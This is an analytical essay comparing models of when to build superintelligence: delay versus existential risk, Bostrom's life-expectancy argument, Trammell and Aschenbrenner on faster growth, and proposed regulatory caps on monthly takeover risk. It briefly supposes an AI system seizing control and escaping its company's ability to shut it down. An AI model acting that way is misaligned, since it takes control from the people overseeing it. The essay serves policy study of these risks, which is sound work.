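Based on a guess about the pace of safety research, McAleese estimates that delaying superintelligence by one year would reduce the risk from AI by about one percentage point. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters together add only about 0.003% risk a year, based on Ord's figures. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese writes, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

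Other dangerous technologies, such as engineered pandemics, are a larger drawback of delay. Ord's estimates of the risk from them add up to about 8% this century, and McAleese considers them the strongest reason to hurry. If a well-behaved superintelligence arrived first, it could help people handle the later technologies, so humanity would face only one dangerous transition without its help instead of several. But hurrying would leave less time for safety research. McAleese prefers to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down the other dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones, a strategy Bostrom named differential technological development.

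Spread evenly over the century, 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, far less than the one point that McAleese expects to gain. On these numbers, delay lowers overall risk until safety research has almost stopped making progress. The comparison leaves out any danger from AI already in use, which was reasonable in 2022. Gan's 0.00235 a month is about 2.8% a year, roughly 900 times McAleese's total for state risks and more than the one-point gain. Someone who accepts both numbers should favour delay before AI poses that much risk, and should want safety progress much faster than one point a year during any later delay.

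### Bostrom on the lives of people now alive

Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive to be best for the people alive today, leaving out future generations. In a forum post about the paper, he explains that he set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that an aligned superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. On his account, a delay therefore means that more people die before it can help them.

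His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. That number depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%. Nor is the 97% a recommended level of risk, since people could also wait and launch a safer system later.

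When Bostrom allows waiting, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The case for launching early is stronger when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little while people keep dying. The best delay is longest when progress is moderate or the initial risk is very high.

The table below shows how much the goal matters when risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the example rate in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*. The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would do as much harm as good. The goal in the first two rows is to minimise existential risk, and in the third it is to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive, using Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years.

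| What waiting costs | Yearly cost | AI risk at the best launch time | Length of wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| State risks only, from McAleese | 0.003% | 0.03% | 71 years |
| All of Ord's risks except AI | 0.09% | 0.9% | 39 years |
| Deaths of people now alive | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |

All three rows use the same forecast of AI risk. The waits of 9 and 39 years differ because of whose future is counted, so better estimates of p(doom) wouldn't settle the disagreement.

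The 2.5% in the last row is the constant death rate that gives a life expectancy of 40 years, and it is too high for the near future. The current 170,000 deaths a day are about 62 million a year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If the rate stayed that low, the best wait would be about 20 years, with a launch risk of 6%. The rate would actually rise as today's population aged, so under these assumptions the best wait is between 9 and 20 years. Bostrom uses a constant rate for simplicity, but it overstates the harm of short delays by a factor of about three.

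In his later models, the best launch date usually moves later if people value the near future more than the distant future. It moves earlier if life after a successful launch would also be much better. The old, the sick and the poor have more reason than others in these models to want an early launch.

Safety progress may speed up once developers have the actual system to study, and this is the complication most relevant to policy. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. If so, the best plan is often to reach artificial general intelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The plan also requires a developer who is able to stop when stopping means giving up the most.

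The mathematician Häggström also cares about people now alive but does not accept the paper's argument. In *full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he has more to lose than a younger person from waiting for new medicine, but he also worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65.

Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious result with a different economic model. In their model, a planner acting for humanity with realistic aversion to risk may prefer not to build transformative AI at all if the chance of extinction can't be reduced to zero. The result reverses only if additional wealth can keep making people better off without limit, so that a rich enough future outweighs the chance of extinction. Bostrom also finds that the recommended waits get longer if each additional year of life is worth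 somewhat less than the last, but he still often favours launching within a few years.

### When going faster lowers the lifetime risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up technology in every sector may raise the risk per period in the short run, yet lower the chance that a human-made catastrophe ever happens. One reason is that society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Another is that society becomes rich enough sooner to put more effort into safety, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier growth model.

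To illustrate the first reason, suppose today's technology has a hazard of 0.1% a year. At the normal pace, a more dangerous kind with a hazard of 1% a year replaces it after 30 years, and a safe kind replaces that one 30 years later.

| Pace of technology | Risk in the first 30 years | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at today's level | 3% | 100% |
| Normal | 3% | 28% |
| Twice as fast | 15% | 15% |

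Doubling the pace makes the first 30 years five times as dangerous but nearly halves the lifetime risk. Stopping has a lower cumulative risk than the normal pace until year 330, though the two are nearly equal over the first 30 years. After year 330, stopping is riskier because the small hazard of today's technology keeps adding up. A government that cares about the next few decades and one that cares about the whole future could therefore accept every number in the table and choose opposite policies.

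In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models that treat technological stagnation as perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, some progress can reduce the danger by bringing protective technology and wealth. They find that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically above zero and may be high. Any slower rate means less consumption and more risk.

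These results depend on the process ending in a safe state and on most of the danger being state risk. If reaching the dangerous level in the example also carried a one-off risk of 20%, the lifetime risks would be 42% at the normal pace and 32% at twice the pace. Going faster would still lower the total risk, but it wouldn't reduce the 20%. Gan also notes an exception, discussed by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, that a faster pace can increase the total risk if the danger of each step rises more than proportionally with speed.

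Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result also assumes that all sectors speed up together, including those that protect people. A race between AI companies may speed up AI much more than the research that makes it safe, and a pause in AI development would still let medicine and biosecurity advance. The result is therefore compatible with McAleese's proposal to slow only the dangerous technologies. The two sides disagree more about how dangerous it is to stay at today's level of technology. McAleese considers today's state risks almost negligible, whereas the case for faster growth depends on existing technology being dangerous enough that people need to move past it.

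### A cap of 1% a month

Some proposals limit risk directly instead of setting a date. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives the example of a law requiring each frontier company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% per month. Independent assessors with broad access to the companies would estimate the risk in advance.

The total risk that a limit like this allows depends on how long the limit lasts. The table shows the most it allows if every company runs a risk of exactly 1% a month and the companies' risks are independent.

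| Time under the cap | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.4% | 30.4% |
| 18 months | 16.5% | 41.9% |
| 30 months | 26.0% | 59.5% |
| 10 years | 70.1% | 97.3% |

The AI Futures Project derived the 1% figure by working backwards. As an example, it combined its estimate of 18 months for a full-speed takeoff with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It estimated that regulation could reduce this chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, 40% averages roughly 1% a month each. The highest monthly risk permitted would have to be above that average, because the early months would probably be safer.

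A 1% monthly cap on risk matches a 40% total limit only if development lasts about 18 months. If the regulation slows development to 30 months, the same cap allows a total risk of nearly 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would then require lowering the cap to an average of about 0.6% a month.

The AI Futures Project calls even the original threshold enormously high, comparing it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A 1% risk over a month is, per hour, about 14,000 times that limit. But the project doubts that companies could easily stay below 1% while AI was improving so fast.

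A regulator could limit total risk by lowering the cap on a schedule. A cap that started at 1% a month per company and halved every year would allow as much risk over all future time as two years at the starting level, or 21% for one company and 51% for three. The regulator could instead set a budget for the whole period. At 1% a month per company, a 10% budget would last ten and a half months with one company and three and a half months with three.

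With monthly assessments, it is also unclear which month a risk belongs to. If a company trains a dangerous system in June and the system seizes control in December, an assessor who looks only for takeovers in June will miss the risk. The AI Futures Project notes that the moment of takeover is also hard to define. Assessors could date it to when a company's chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre, or to when a billion people are dead, but by then it may be far too late to intervene. The project also worries that a cap on near-term risk would give companies too little reason to do long-term safety research.

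### Gan's test of two promises

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. The model uses the AI Futures Project's figures of 18 months and 75%. No stage of development may be delayed by more than 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The limit on monthly risk is 0.0492 for three companies together, or about 1.6% each.

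Keeping both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. Without further safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months (the original 18 plus 12). If research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

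That calculation leaves no computing power for developing the AI, so meeting the 57% requirement doesn't guarantee success. Gan therefore tests a policy in which the company uses all its computing power for safety research in the first year, then follows the original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so keeping up the original pace takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether some other policy would work.

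At the full assumed productivity, the policy leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At 69% of that productivity, it leaves 8%. Comparing this 8% with the 75% understates the policy's benefit, because the 75% assumes full productivity. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of the value over the first two.

The choice of end date matters here even over months. After 18 months, the full-speed companies have finished and run the whole 75% risk. By Gan's formulas, the slower policy has run a risk of less than 2% by then, but it still has a year to go, including the most dangerous stage. Comparing the two at month 18 would count about 6 percentage points of postponed risk as prevented. Gan makes the fair comparison, at the end of each development path. But he assumes that the danger stops once AI surpasses the top experts, so the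 slower policy's total of 8% isn't a lifetime risk.

A ceiling alone offers much less protection. If the risk stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, it would add up to 77%, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. If safety research is weak and there is no firm deadline, the ceiling can increase the total risk, because it lowers the risk in each dangerous month but adds many more of those months. For example, if research is a quarter as productive as assumed and the full-speed risk is still 75%, obeying the ceiling delays development by up to 52 months and raises the risk to 95%.

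Almost all of these inputs are judgements or assumptions. The 75%, the 18 months, the 40% under regulation and the year's lead over China are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the 40% by assuming that the regulation works like a 12-month pause. Two other assumptions are that the hazard is split equally between state and step hazard, and that three quarters of it falls in the second half of AI's improvement. The best-supported input is the growth of computing power. The amount used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

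Replacing the 75% with 25%, 10% or 5% doesn't change the 57% and 69% thresholds, as long as the ceiling is lowered to match. The conclusion that safety research must be productive is therefore more reliable than the specific risk levels. But a regulator would need evidence that the research is that productive before making both promises.

Gan also disagrees with Bostrom and the AI Futures Project, who favour saving a limited delay until more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning, when the AI in use is still fairly safe and everything learned protects the later stages. Pausing then lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. If research becomes three times as productive along the way and half of what people learn early stops being useful for stronger models, the best start moves to about month nine. Even so, waiting until then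 leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. For a regulator unsure which case holds, pausing too early seems the smaller mistake, especially since a dangerous system may already be in use by month nine.

### Choosing a horizon for a decision

If the concern is the survival of people now alive, an estimate should cover the rest of their lives, roughly the next hundred years, and count deaths from all causes. By this measure, postponing a catastrophe can be as good as preventing it. A person who is 50 in 2026 would be 104 in 2080, so delaying the transition to superintelligence from 2040 to 2080 would probably spare them the danger, but it would also deprive them of any medical advances that superintelligence might bring. Someone born in 2026 would be 54 in 2080 and would still face the risk.

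For policy this decade, it makes more sense to compare the options at the same stage of AI development than on the same date. For each option, the comparison should run from now until the AI transition is over, plus some decades if slow disempowerment is a concern, and should include the risk from existing AI and other dangers along the way. A calendar date is still useful for planning, since governments need to know how much time they have, but it shouldn't be used to judge which policy is safest.

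For humanity's whole future, the relevant figure is the lifetime risk from all causes. Forty years is very short on that scale, and the delay to 2080 is worthwhile if it lowers the conditional risk from 20% to below 17%. Thorstad's models showed that the value of this improvement depends on whether the risk stays low afterwards.
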